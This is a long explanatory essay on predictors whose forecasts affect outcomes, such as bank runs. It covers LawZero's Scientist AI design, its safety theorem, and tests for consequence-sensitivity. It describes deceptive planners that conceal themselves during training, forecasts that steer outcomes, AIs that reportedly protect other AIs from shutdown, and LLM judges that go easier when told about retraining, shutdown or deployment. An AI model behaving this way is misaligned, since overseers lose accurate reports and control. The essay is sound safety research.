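The dataset belongs to the past, so an exchange does not change it, and we can replace D with σD. The numerator is then the prior probability of the exchanged version of "y and x and D", and the denominator is the prior probability of the exchanged version of "x and D". Exchanges preserve prior probabilities, so both are unchanged, and the fraction equals Pₙ(y | x).

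The proof uses only the fact that the dataset belongs to the past, so it works equally well for a predictor that has updated on a false record. A predictor that is sure the bank's vault is empty when it is full can still be perfectly invariant.

### Always choosing one of two fixed points

Suppose the bank with self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 fails with probability 0.5 if the newspaper prints nothing. Its response function is then symmetric, so printing 0.1 makes failure as unlikely as printing 0.9 makes survival. If the prior gives the newspaper equal probability of printing p and 1 − p, there is an exchange that swaps failure with survival and each printed forecast p with 1 − p.

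A predictor that always returns 0.1 gives failure a probability of 0.1 and survival 0.9. The exchange swaps failure and survival, so an invariant predictor must give them equal probabilities. The definition therefore rules out this predictor and, for the same reason, one that always returns 0.9. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would have ruled out neither, because every forecast would have been correct.

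An invariant predictor whose probabilities add up must answer 0.5 when asked only whether the bank will fail. It can still answer more specific questions, giving failure a probability of 0.1 if the newspaper prints 0.1 and 0.9 if it prints 0.9. These answers match under the exchange. LawZero's audited program then chooses which forecast to publish. The formal definition doesn't yet cover questions about setting the published number from outside, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. But the same reasoning applies if publication is treated as one more condition.

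This protection is only as neutral as the prior. Suppose the prior is certain that the newspaper will print 0.9. Failure then has a prior probability of 0.9 and survival 0.1, so the two cannot be exchanged. A predictor that returns 0.9 is then both invariant and accurate, and the bank fails nine times in ten. Bengio and colleagues accept this dependence as unavoidable, because the honest posterior changes with the prior and any acceptable definition has to allow that posterior. They therefore assume that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to bring about an outcome.

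### Favouring predictable outcomes

The score-maximising predictor in the opening bank example pushes the bank towards whichever outcome is already more likely. A definition that catches only predictors that favour survival or favour failure would therefore miss it.

A worked example from Bengio and colleagues shows how a predictor might steer outcomes without being excluded. A number starts at zero and repeatedly moves one step up or down. The predictor publishes the chance of an upward move, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual chance. Their exchange swaps up with down throughout the process. This excludes a predictor that steers the number towards 10, because the mirror image would have to steer towards −10. As they point out, it does not exclude steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

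It also fails to exclude a predictor that makes the moves more predictable by pushing the number away from zero. This predictor forecasts a 3/4 chance of an upward move when the number is positive and a 1/4 chance when it is negative. When the number is not zero, the expected Brier penalty per move is therefore 0.1875 instead of 0.25. The predictor doesn't favour a direction overall, since after 100 moves the number is typically about 50 steps from where it started and is equally likely to be above or below.

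The full definition requires invariance under every exchange, not just this reflection. If the prior treats the forecasts published for different moves as independent and uniformly distributed, reversing a single move is also an exchange. An invariant predictor must then give up and down equal probabilities at every move, so it cannot push the number in either direction.

A predictor can still favour certainty if it distorts the probabilities of all equally probable events in the same way. Suppose it multiplies the true probability's distance from one half by 5/3, so that 0.68 becomes 0.80. This predictor is invariant because its answer depends only on the event's probability, which no exchange alters. The table shows its answers for the opening bank next to those of a predictor that falsely believes the depositors' response function is 0.48 + 0.4p.

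| If the newspaper prints | True risk | Stretched probability | Answer from the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.567 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

LawZero's program looks for a forecast that equals the predictor's estimate of what will happen once that forecast is printed. With either of these predictors, the only such forecast is 0.80, which is also the one with the highest expected score. For the sounder bank, where f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p, the program prints 0.20 when it uses the stretching predictor, and this is again the forecast with the highest expected score. These forecasts make both banks' fates more certain by pushing the weaker bank toward failure and the sounder one toward survival.

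Checking whether probabilities add up would expose the stretching, because the predictor gives 0.80 to a set of 68 tickets but only about 0.23 to each half of it. The same check would not expose the false belief, because probabilities based on a mistake about the past can still add up. The predictor could make a different mistake about each bank, always one that makes the outcome more certain, and still be invariant.

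Invariance therefore rules out many arbitrary preferences between futures, but it does not exclude every predictor that favours predictable outcomes. Both predictors in the table are inaccurate, and LawZero excludes them with a separate requirement that the training objective be zero for the honest posterior and positive for everything else.

### Applying the definition to training

A partly trained predictor makes lopsided errors, and a newly initialised one almost certainly violates the equation. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance of the objective and the training process, rather than of every trained predictor.

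Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the exchanged question. If Q overrates heads, for example, σQ overrates tails by the same amount. An objective J is invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ),

so that both errors cost the same. A training process is invariant if the step from one predictor to the next is as likely as the corresponding step between their exchanged versions. It must be as ready to correct the error about heads as the error about tails.

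At this level the definition does catch a reward for predictability. Take the mirror-image bank again, along with a sealed lottery that has a 50 per cent chance of paying out. One predictor publishes 0.9 for the bank's failure and returns 0.5 for the lottery. Its exchanged version publishes 0.5 for the bank and returns 0.9 for the lottery. If graders use what happens after publication, the expected Brier penalties are

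- 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 for the original,
- 0.25 + 0.41 = 0.66 for the exchanged version.

The penalties differ because a forecast can make the bank's outcome more predictable but not the lottery's. Scoring published forecasts on live outcomes is therefore not an invariant objective, even though the Brier score is symmetric between failure and survival. An objective that measures squared distance from the honest posterior, which is 0.5 for both events, gives each predictor the same penalty, 0.16.

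LawZero also has an informal rule, Requirement 3.36. The objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model must contain no signal that favours a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The rule covers predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones, so a developer can't reward the predictor for simulated outcomes in place of live ones. Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, and they may include outcomes observed after deployment as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run.

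Bengio and colleagues say that one way to meet the rule is to split the objective in two. One part trains the predictor's explanations of the existing records. The other trains its predictions of the future from those explanations, with a stop-gradient so that errors about the future cannot alter beliefs about the past. This would remove one way training could produce the convenient false belief about depositors. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether the split makes training invariant in the formal sense.

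The connection between the informal rule and the formal definition is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards particular outcomes cannot be invariant. Suppose such an objective ranks one of two equally accurate predictors higher because that predictor brings about a favoured future. Swapping the favoured future with an equally probable one should reverse the ranking, but an invariant objective would have to leave it unchanged.

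That argument covers only one kind of violation, and nobody has shown that the two requirements are equivalent. An objective can fail the formal definition without rewarding any consequence. For example, if developers tested a predictor on heads a thousand times as often as on tails, errors about heads would count for more, and the objective would not be invariant. LawZero's design also requires that training questions be selected symmetrically.

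Auditors would find the formal definition hard to apply to a finished predictor. To prove a violation, they would have to exchange two future statements that the prior treats as equally probable given everything in the past. Such pairs are easy to find for coin tosses. But a real bank's failure and its survival usually have different probabilities, and nobody can compute LawZero's prior over all describable worlds to find an exact match for either. Bengio and colleagues call the definition a specification, not a practical test of behaviour. They say the training requirement may need relaxing, though they hope to construct an objective that satisfies it by design.

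## Whether training without outcome feedback yields a predictor without outcome preferences

LawZero's requirements apply to the training process, but the newspaper prints the finished network's answers. Developers can remove every reward for influencing the bank and still produce a network whose answers depend on how those answers will affect the bank.

Suppose two networks have learned from the same 10,000 records of past banks and give identical answers on all of them. When a question states that the newspaper will print the forecast, the first network returns 0.60. The second does too, unless the question is dated after the last record, in which case it returns 1, the forecast that harms the bank most. Gradient descent changes a network only in response to its errors on the training questions, and both networks make the same errors on these records, so nothing in the training turns the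 second network into the first. Removing the reward for influence removes one reason to expect the second network, but how likely it is depends on what else training favours.

The most developed attempt to close this gap is LawZero's Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues locate the danger partway through training. A randomly initialised network is harmless because it has no coherent goals, and so is the ideal scientist that training aims to produce, but the network might acquire goals along the way.

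### A dataset that separates facts from claims

People write with purposes, and a network that learns to continue their text may learn those purposes too. LawZero would therefore rewrite its training text as statements that are true whatever the writer's motives. For example, the rumour "the bank is insolvent" would become "a depositor wrote on 3 May that the bank is insolvent". Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act and use it by default for most sources. They use a separate factual form only for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements.

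The predictor also uses the factual form for things nobody has observed. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Whenever the record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer has to include X itself among its proposals. So to account for the depositor's message, the predictor must estimate the probability that the bank is insolvent, as well as consider explanations such as a grudge or a misread headline.

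Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would start to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on the rewritten records would learn from the extra text mainly about the people who write such things.

The newspaper can then ask, in the factual form, whether the bank will fail, instead of asking what a banking analyst would write about it. This works only if the factual form keeps its intended meaning on subjects where almost all the records are claims. Bengio and colleagues assume it will, because one fact can explain many claims. For example, a real shortage of cash would explain the rumour, the analyst's warning and the owners' denials more compactly than a separate story for each. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

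### Beliefs about the past and forecasts of the future

The objective J(Q) measures how far the predictor Q is from the Bayesian posterior Pₙ. The n records in the dataset Dₙ are fixed, so this target is fixed too, and the effects of a published forecast do not feed back into training.

The split objective that Bengio and colleagues suggest, with a stop-gradient (sg) between beliefs about the past and forecasts of the future, has the form

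J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past contains the beliefs, and Q_future contains the forecasts. In the bank case, the predictor learns from Q_past how depositors have reacted to forecasts, and from Q_future how to work out what effect a printed 0.60 would have if they react that way again.

The construction assumes that the same causal laws govern the past and the future. This condition is hard to meet when a newspaper's readers have never seen an AI's forecast, because there is no record of how they respond to one. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small artificial cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. Their predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan that takes several answers.

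In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, contrasted the Scientist AI with older oracles. He said earlier researchers thought they would have to train an oracle by rewarding good predictions, and such an oracle could lie today so that people would give it more computing power or make the world easier to predict. The Scientist AI, he said, would learn only to explain past data. The contrast is a little unfair to the counterfactual oracle, which avoids the same incentive by earning its reward one question at a time. Removing that incentive does not show, for either design, that the second of the two networks will not appear.

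### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues address that possibility in Theorem 5.26, which bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. People choose a harmful event H and a limit on how much extra risk of H they will accept. The predictor's answers pass through LawZero's guardrail, which relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A predictor is dangerous if its released answers, taken together, would raise the log-odds of H by more than the limit, compared with releasing nothing. This comparison uses the honest posterior's probabilities because nobody has access to the true ones.

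A dangerous predictor is therefore typically one that underestimates harm often enough for the guardrail to let a harmful series of answers through.

Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so it produces a probability distribution over predictors. Call this distribution ν₀ at the start and νₜ after t steps. Now sort all predictors into narrow bands by their loss J. The bound uses two numbers:

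- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band under the starting distribution.
- C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, within any band and at any step.

The theorem states that

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof takes three steps.

1. The probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each one: νₜ(dangerous) = Σ νₜ(dangerous | B) νₜ(B), summed over the bands B.
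2. Within each band, the share after t steps is at most C times the share at the start, which is at most R. So each share is at most C × R.
3. The weights νₜ(B) add up to 1, and an average of numbers no larger than C × R is itself no larger than C × R.

If one predictor in a million is dangerous at every loss level (R = 1/1,000,000) and training multiplies that share by at most 100 (C = 100), the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. If training can multiply the share by a million, the bound is 1 and gives no information. A finite C will usually exist, because no share can exceed 1, but LawZero needs a C far smaller than 1/R.

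Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic given the assumption about C, and say neither number can be computed directly in practice. The proof uses neither consequence-invariance nor the separation of facts from claims. The same inequality would hold for a predictor trained on live outcomes if its C were small enough. LawZero's ban on outcome feedback serves here only as a reason to expect a small C, because training without a signal about consequences cannot directly select for dangerous predictors.

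The honest posterior must also be safe behind the guardrail, and checking each answer separately does not ensure this. Suppose the guardrail withholds any forecast that raises the log-odds of a banking crisis by 0.5 or more. Ten forecasts that each raise them by 0.4 would all pass. If their effects add up, they would raise the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 5 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who reject the assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor is also safe in the limit. This result doesn't establish whether the predictor is safe after a finite amount of training, which is all anyone can carry out.

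### Ten thousand errors in the same direction

The argument that R is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. It fits the failure of a single bank poorly, because one false belief about the bank's depositors may be enough to cause it.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to users who were healthy at the start, and the chatbot would probably have to bring it about through a long series of replies, each of which the guardrail wrongly approves. Take 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of the predictors at a given loss level make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

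0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

That number is tiny almost entirely because the calculation assumes the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in a million has a single fault that affects every case, such as treating a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign of recovery. The share of predictors making any particular error can still be 1 per cent, but the share making all 10,000 errors is now at least one in a million. Neural networks can be expected to have such faults because they use the same parameters and learned concepts for many questions.

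Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R is the actual share of dangerous predictors, so it already reflects any shared faults. But the size of R determines how large C can be before the bound stops being useful. If R is 10^(−20,000), the bound is reassuring even if training enormously favours dangerous predictors, but if R is one in a million, a millionfold preference makes the bound worthless.

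LawZero also requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight. The chatbot fault would therefore raise the loss, and further training should tend to remove it eventually. This does not make R small, however, because R is the largest share in any band, including those that training passes through early.

An appendix to the paper replaces the multiplication with geometry. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Predictors with the same loss have arrows of the same length, and in the simplest case every direction is equally likely. Suppose there are a million dimensions and the harm depends on 10,000 of them. On average, those 10,000 receive 1 per cent of the squared error. Their formula limits how often they receive much more:

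| Share of squared error on the harm-relevant questions | Largest possible fraction of predictors |
|---|---|
| At least 2% | about 10^(−850) |
| At least 10% | about 10^(−31,000) |

These fractions are tiny because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions rarely lies close to a small group of them. But real errors need not point in every direction equally often. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the fractions can be much larger if harm-relevant errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes, since many more predictors have errors in those directions.

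### Whether good prediction requires planning

An inner optimiser is part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a set of working notes, gives reasons to expect one in a predictor. The notes use "consequentialist" to mean a system that considers a wide range of actions and uses whichever best serves its objective. They assume that all the training data was fixed in advance and that nobody acted on the system's outputs during training. They concern predictors in general and do not discuss LawZero's design.

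According to the notes, hard prediction problems favour general abilities, and a general predictor already makes thousands of choices per second about which inputs to attend to, which line of calculation to continue and when to stop. Training has shaped all these choices to improve accuracy. If the system later becomes able to affect the world, its behaviour would most naturally generalise to using that ability for accuracy too. A network that had learned to plan its own calculations might then treat the printed forecast as one more step that can reduce its error, and return 0.80 for the bank. The notes present this as a default assumption rather than a confident prediction.

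A commenter replied that gradient descent improves a network gradually. Before a network could reliably tell training from deployment, it would sometimes mistake training for deployment and distort a forecast when doing so could achieve nothing. Suppose 60 per cent of the recorded banks of some type failed. Forecasting 0.80 for them instead of 0.60 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty and brings no benefit, so training would weaken whatever part of the network produced that forecast.

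The author answered that a network too limited to see the opportunity would behave exactly like a harmless one, and that by the time it could see the opportunity it would be deceptive, so it would never make an error during training. The commenter objected that the same reasoning applies to a network that crashes after training, or one that displays a picture of a paperclip. All these networks fit the training data equally well, so someone has to explain why training would produce the planner rather than one of the others. It also seems easier to learn not to plan than to learn to plan and hide it.

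The commenter's argument is strong for a network that learns everything from scratch under an accuracy objective, because half-formed planning should reduce its accuracy. The argument is weaker for a network that can already recognise its situation when this training begins. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

Bengio and colleagues' reply to the objection does not depend on how a planner arose. They argue that a planner would have to produce wrong answers to do harm. Either its reasoning would appear in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could read it, or the predictor would give many coordinated wrong answers, which the objective penalises. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly expect explicit causal explanations to make hidden goals easier to find. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs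 it cannot put into words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

The reply also depends on what the objective covers. In the theorem, J covers every question that the predictor could receive, so the network that returns 1 after the last recorded date has a positive loss. A real training run can only sample questions and approximate the posterior. LawZero's design narrows this gap because its training questions can concern future dates and the effects of publication. But those questions have no recorded outcomes, so training can only check the forecasts against the predictor's beliefs about the past. A planner that gave wrong answers only where those checks were weak would be hard to remove.

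### Aims learned from the people it predicts

To forecast a run on the bank, a predictor has to forecast the actions of people with plans of their own. These might include a short seller, an investor who profits when the bank's shares fall. If the predictor can predict what the short seller would tell depositors, it contains a calculation of how to make the bank fail. That calculation might come to influence the predictor's own answers.

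Bengio takes this risk seriously in today's language models. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a by-product of rewards, because the protecting system gains nothing obvious. But people also protect others like themselves, so he suspects that imitation of human text is a large part of the cause.

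LawZero's answer is to separate facts from claims. An ordinary language model learns to produce the short seller's message, and a suitable prompt can put it in that role. The Scientist AI learns that the short seller wrote the message and tries to infer why, treating the short seller's aim as a fact about the world. It then outputs a probability instead of a message. Bengio and colleagues add that if the records pointed to a hidden hostile actor, harms from that actor would have a high probability under an honest posterior, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

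This removes the most direct way that imitating an aim could lead to acting on it. But the same network parameters process both kinds of records, even though their wording differs. Nobody has yet shown that the calculations for modelling a short seller are used only for questions about short sellers.

The ability to role-play also remains. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor keeps all the information needed to predict the next word of a text. A program could query the predictor for the probability of each possible next word in the short seller's message, and assemble the message from the results. Fornasiere and colleagues would stop public users from asking about the behaviour of agents. This restriction deals with misuse but leaves the knowledge in the network.

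LawZero also intends to use knowledge of this kind. Bengio said the predictor could use records of what agents did and what followed to learn to estimate how likely an action is to achieve a given goal. A later version would use these estimates to choose actions. That version's safety would then depend on the predictor having no preference among the goals it has learned how to reach.

### Trained networks and random networks

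Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and suggested that not much evil can come from such a network. But a random network is harmless largely because it is incompetent. The theorem compares the trained predictor with random networks that have the same loss. At a low loss, these are all good forecasters, and they are so rare that nobody could find one by drawing weights at random. The harmlessness of ordinary random networks is therefore weak evidence about R at the loss levels where people would deploy a predictor.

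Training also doesn't pick evenly from the networks in a band. Gradient descent reaches some far more easily than others, and it often favours networks that reuse one simple procedure across many questions over networks that store a separate answer to each. This helps trained networks handle new questions. Honest forecasting and general-purpose planning are both reusable procedures of this kind. The bound can fail if training makes dangerous networks more common than an even pick would, by a factor of about 1/R, even if honest forecasters are still more common than planners.

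Bengio and colleagues reply that training responds to features such as gradient size, the remaining errors and the curvature of the loss. Training would strongly favour dangerous networks only if one of these features happened to indicate which networks are dangerous. They expect the logarithm of C to grow roughly in proportion to the number of errors the harm requires, not to the much larger number of possible questions.

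Even if they are right, the bound may not be small. In the geometric example, the harm depends on 10,000 dimensions. If training multiplied the share of dangerous networks by 1.22 for each dimension, C would be about 10^864, which more than cancels a rarity of 10^(−850). If the harm instead required 10 per cent of the squared error to fall on those dimensions, training would have to multiply the share by nearly 1,400 for each dimension to cancel the greater rarity. The size of the bound therefore depends on how concentrated the errors must be and how much training increases the share of dangerous networks, and neither is known for any realistic harm.

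Two further considerations in the paper offer limited reassurance. Networks usually start with outputs near one half, which makes very low estimates of harm rare at first. But most answers are harmless, so an accurate predictor has to give low estimates for most questions, and this protection fades as the loss falls. Adding random noise during training might also dilute any accidental concentration of dangerous networks, but Bengio and colleagues say that the effect of noise on C still needs theoretical and experimental study.

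### Plans for a first version

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July statement that announced the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It mentions experiments to test those assumptions but reports no results. LawZero does not seem to have published results from a trained Scientist AI since then, and there seem to be no detailed outside assessments of the theorem.

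Before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero hoped to show improvements in honesty at a small scale. It could do this by training models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, or by continuing to train an existing language model on the rewritten data with the new objective. He said the mathematics probably would not apply to the earliest versions, because they would not meet all its conditions, but he still thought they could be useful as guardrails for other AI systems.

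The guarantee requires training from scratch, so it would not cover a converted language model, which would start with whatever aims it had learned from human text and rewards. If the new training made such a model less deceptive, that would be encouraging evidence for the method, but it would not show how often the method creates new aims in a network that began with none. The small models trained from scratch would provide better evidence about that, although they may be too limited to plan in the way the objection describes.

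## Tests for sensitivity to consequences

A developer who cannot prove that a trained predictor ignores the effects of its answers can still test it by asking questions. The developer can tell the predictor whether anyone will read its forecast, ask what each possible forecast would cause, or pose questions that have two equally accurate answers. These tests don't require access to the predictor's parameters.

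### Changing only whether the answer will be read

The tester asks for the probability of failure in two separate conversations, changing only what will happen to the answer. In one, the tester says that the newspaper will print it. In the other, the tester says that a machine will store it, unread, until the month is over.

In the opening example, publishing the forecast changes the bank's probability of failure. An honest predictor should therefore move from 0.45 to 0.60, so a change in the answer does not show steering. A better test uses a bank for which publication does not change the correct answer. Suppose a matched bank responds to printed forecasts exactly as the opening bank does, but fails with probability 0.60 if nobody reads a forecast.

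| Predictor | Opening bank, unread | Opening bank, printed | Matched bank, unread | Matched bank, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its readers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Self-consistent | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score-maximising | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An honest predictor that accurately models the depositors should not change its answer for the matched bank. It should not change its answers to questions about tomorrow's temperature either, and these don't require it to model anyone, because readers cannot change the weather.

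Language models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. The best measurements of this come from LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran one judge's comparisons of two models without changing anything, and 21.2 per cent of the results for individual prompts changed. The two models were closely matched, which makes such changes more likely. A tester therefore has to ask each version of a question many times and compare the average answers. If repeated forecasts have a standard deviation of ten points, 100 answers to each version give a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference between the averages.

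Rewording a prompt can also change the output. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that meant the same thing. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, even after allowing for how often a judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. The test of readership therefore needs a third version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The newspaper has moved its archive to another building." Only a shift larger than the one this sentence causes counts as a response to being read.

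The test can miss a predictor that has learned to influence outcomes but doesn't adjust its forecasts when no one will read them. Reinforcement learning on printed forecasts might select exaggeration for its effects and teach a network to exaggerate every forecast. The network would then return 0.80 for the matched bank whether or not anyone would read the answer, so the test would show no shift. Comparing its unread forecasts with outcomes would expose the error.

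### Reconstructing the response function

The tester can also ask the predictor what its forecasts would do, and then check which of the candidate answers it actually gives. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask for the probability of failure if the newspaper prints nothing.
2. In separate conversations, ask for the probability of failure if the newspaper prints 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. The question should say that a random draw picked the printed number, so that the predictor does not treat a high number as evidence about the bank's accounts.
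3. Fit a curve to the answers, and calculate the self-consistent and score-maximising forecasts from it.
4. In another conversation, ask for the forecast that the newspaper will print.

If the fitted curve is a straight line a + bp, the self-consistent forecast is a/(1 − b). Under the Brier score, with b below one half, the score-maximising forecast is

(2a − b)/(2 − 4b),

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside it. With a = 0.36 and b = 0.4, the two forecasts are 0.60 and 0.80. A final answer near 0.45 suggests that the predictor ignored its readers, one near 0.60 that it allowed for them, and one near 0.80 that it chose the forecast for its score.

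The score-maximising forecast is hard to estimate precisely. If the tester finds the self-consistent forecast correctly but measures the slope as 0.35 instead of 0.40, the calculated score-maximising forecast is 0.72. If the measured slope is 0.45, it is 1. A tester should therefore look at whether the system's forecast is above or below 0.60, and repeat the procedure on different banks.

The sounder bank described earlier helps distinguish a score-maximising predictor from a pessimistic one, because its score-maximising forecast of 0.20 is below its self-consistent forecast of 0.40. A pessimistic predictor would forecast too high for both banks, whereas a score-maximising one would forecast too high for the weaker bank and too low for the sounder one.

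All of this relies on the predictor's own account of how depositors react. If the predictor wrongly estimated the response function as 0.48 + 0.4p, it would report that curve and return the curve's self-consistent forecast, 0.80. The test would then classify it as honest. Outcomes can expose the error, because banks actually fail with probability 0.68 after a forecast of 0.80 is printed. About 60 similar banks would be enough for the 12-point gap to reach two standard errors. But outcomes check the curve only at printed forecasts, and they don't show whether an error is accidental or serves an aim.

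### Counting choices between equally accurate answers

Steering is hardest to detect when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the bank with self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would fail with probability 0.5 if nobody read a forecast. A printed 0.1 and a printed 0.9 would then be equally accurate. The tester writes 100 questions of this kind about different subjects, each with one outcome that a predictor might favour, such as a bank surviving or a plant staying open, and counts how often the answer brings that outcome about.

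If the predictor has no preference and breaks ties at random, the expected count over 100 questions is 50. Chance alone would produce a count of at least 65 or at most 35 with a probability of about 0.004. The usual 5 per cent standard requires a count of at least 61 or at most 39. A predictor that favoured the outcome 60 per cent of the time would score below 61 slightly more often than not, so 100 questions can reliably detect only a fairly strong preference. The tester should record answers of 0.5 separately, because they favour neither side.

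Half the questions should ask for the probability of the favoured outcome and half for the probability of its opposite, because a model's answers to the two may not add up to 100%. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 language models 60 pairs of questions, each pair asking for the probability of a success and of the matching failure. Their score adds the two percentages and subtracts 100. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, and the other two scored −5.1 and −7.7. When the question included the probability, every model repeated it and the score was zero.

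Exchanging a model's two answers leaves its score unchanged, so a positive score cannot show optimism, which is how Cho and Koshiyama interpret it. A model that gives success 60 per cent and failure 50 per cent scores +10, and so does one that gives success 50 per cent and failure 60 per cent. The results do show that most of these models overstate the probability of whichever event the question names. If every question asked about failure, this bias could look like a preference for banks to fail, but it cancels out when equal numbers of questions ask about success and failure.

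A lopsided count does not establish its cause. A predictor that slightly underestimated failures might settle on 0.1 every time, because repeated correction moves a starting point just below 0.5 down to 0.1. To check for this bias, the tester can ask the same questions with a promise that nobody will read the answers. If the predictor then returns 0.5 but favours survival when its forecast will be printed, biased beliefs about the banks are a less likely explanation. The questions also need to differ in substance, since 100 copies of one question may all repeat a single accident of training.

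### An early experiment on training methods

Developers can also test a training method before they use it on a predictor. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built tiny environments in which a learner could raise its score either by doing the task or by changing the data it would face later. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they used the environments to find out which training methods lead a learner to act on the incentive.

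In one prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero. The best prediction for the current step is zero for each. But predicting above 0.5 for one number removes all the variation from the other on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but makes the next step easier to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to make later predictions easier.

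Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but learners now often made the false prediction, particularly in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

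In Krueger and colleagues' second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now but adds a full point to the next round. Each learner is meant to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. Basic reinforcement learning produced defection, but population-based training with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners often produced cooperation. This happened even when replacement took place after every round, because a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is receiving the extra point from the previous round.

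Q-learning can fail the test without a population of learners. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, although Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a rival. For newspaper forecasts, this would mean rotating predictors among towns, and it would work only if a forecast's effects arrived after the predictor had moved on. With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those of ordinary training, and no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time. However, with 10 learners and replacement after every round, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative.

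Swapping did not clearly help in a more realistic simulation, where a news service predicted which articles its users would click. Seeing an article made users more interested in its subject, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Across 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only with learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test on weak predictors could have missed it. Swapping made no clear difference to the changes in interests, perhaps because the copies of the environment had diverged and needed different predictions.

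These experiments, like Hudson's work with toy predictors that learned to keep a reader away from unpredictable actions, test whether a training method rewards influence. A method that passes these tests may still produce a network that uses its influence later. Hudson lists this as a separate possibility for a model that learns only from historical data and then recognises that its forecasts can affect the outcome.

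### Judges that know what their verdicts will cause

Nobody seems to have published a version of the bank tests for language models that forecast, and the closest evidence concerns models used as judges. A verdict on whether a text is harmful differs from a forecast of a bank run because what happens after the verdict doesn't change how harmful the text is. An honest judge should therefore ignore the consequences of its verdict unless they are evidence about the text.

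In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included good answers, subtly harmful ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Each judge saw every response under four conditions, for 18,240 judgments in all. In one condition, the judges were told of no consequences. In each of the other three, they were told one consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

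The largest shift they highlight came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On subtly harmful responses from one benchmark, it labelled 33.1 per cent unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences and 23.3 per cent when high scores would earn deployment. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points over two safety benchmarks. The individual results in their full tables give smaller averages, though all are still negative:

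| Judge | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −2.6 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −2.4 |

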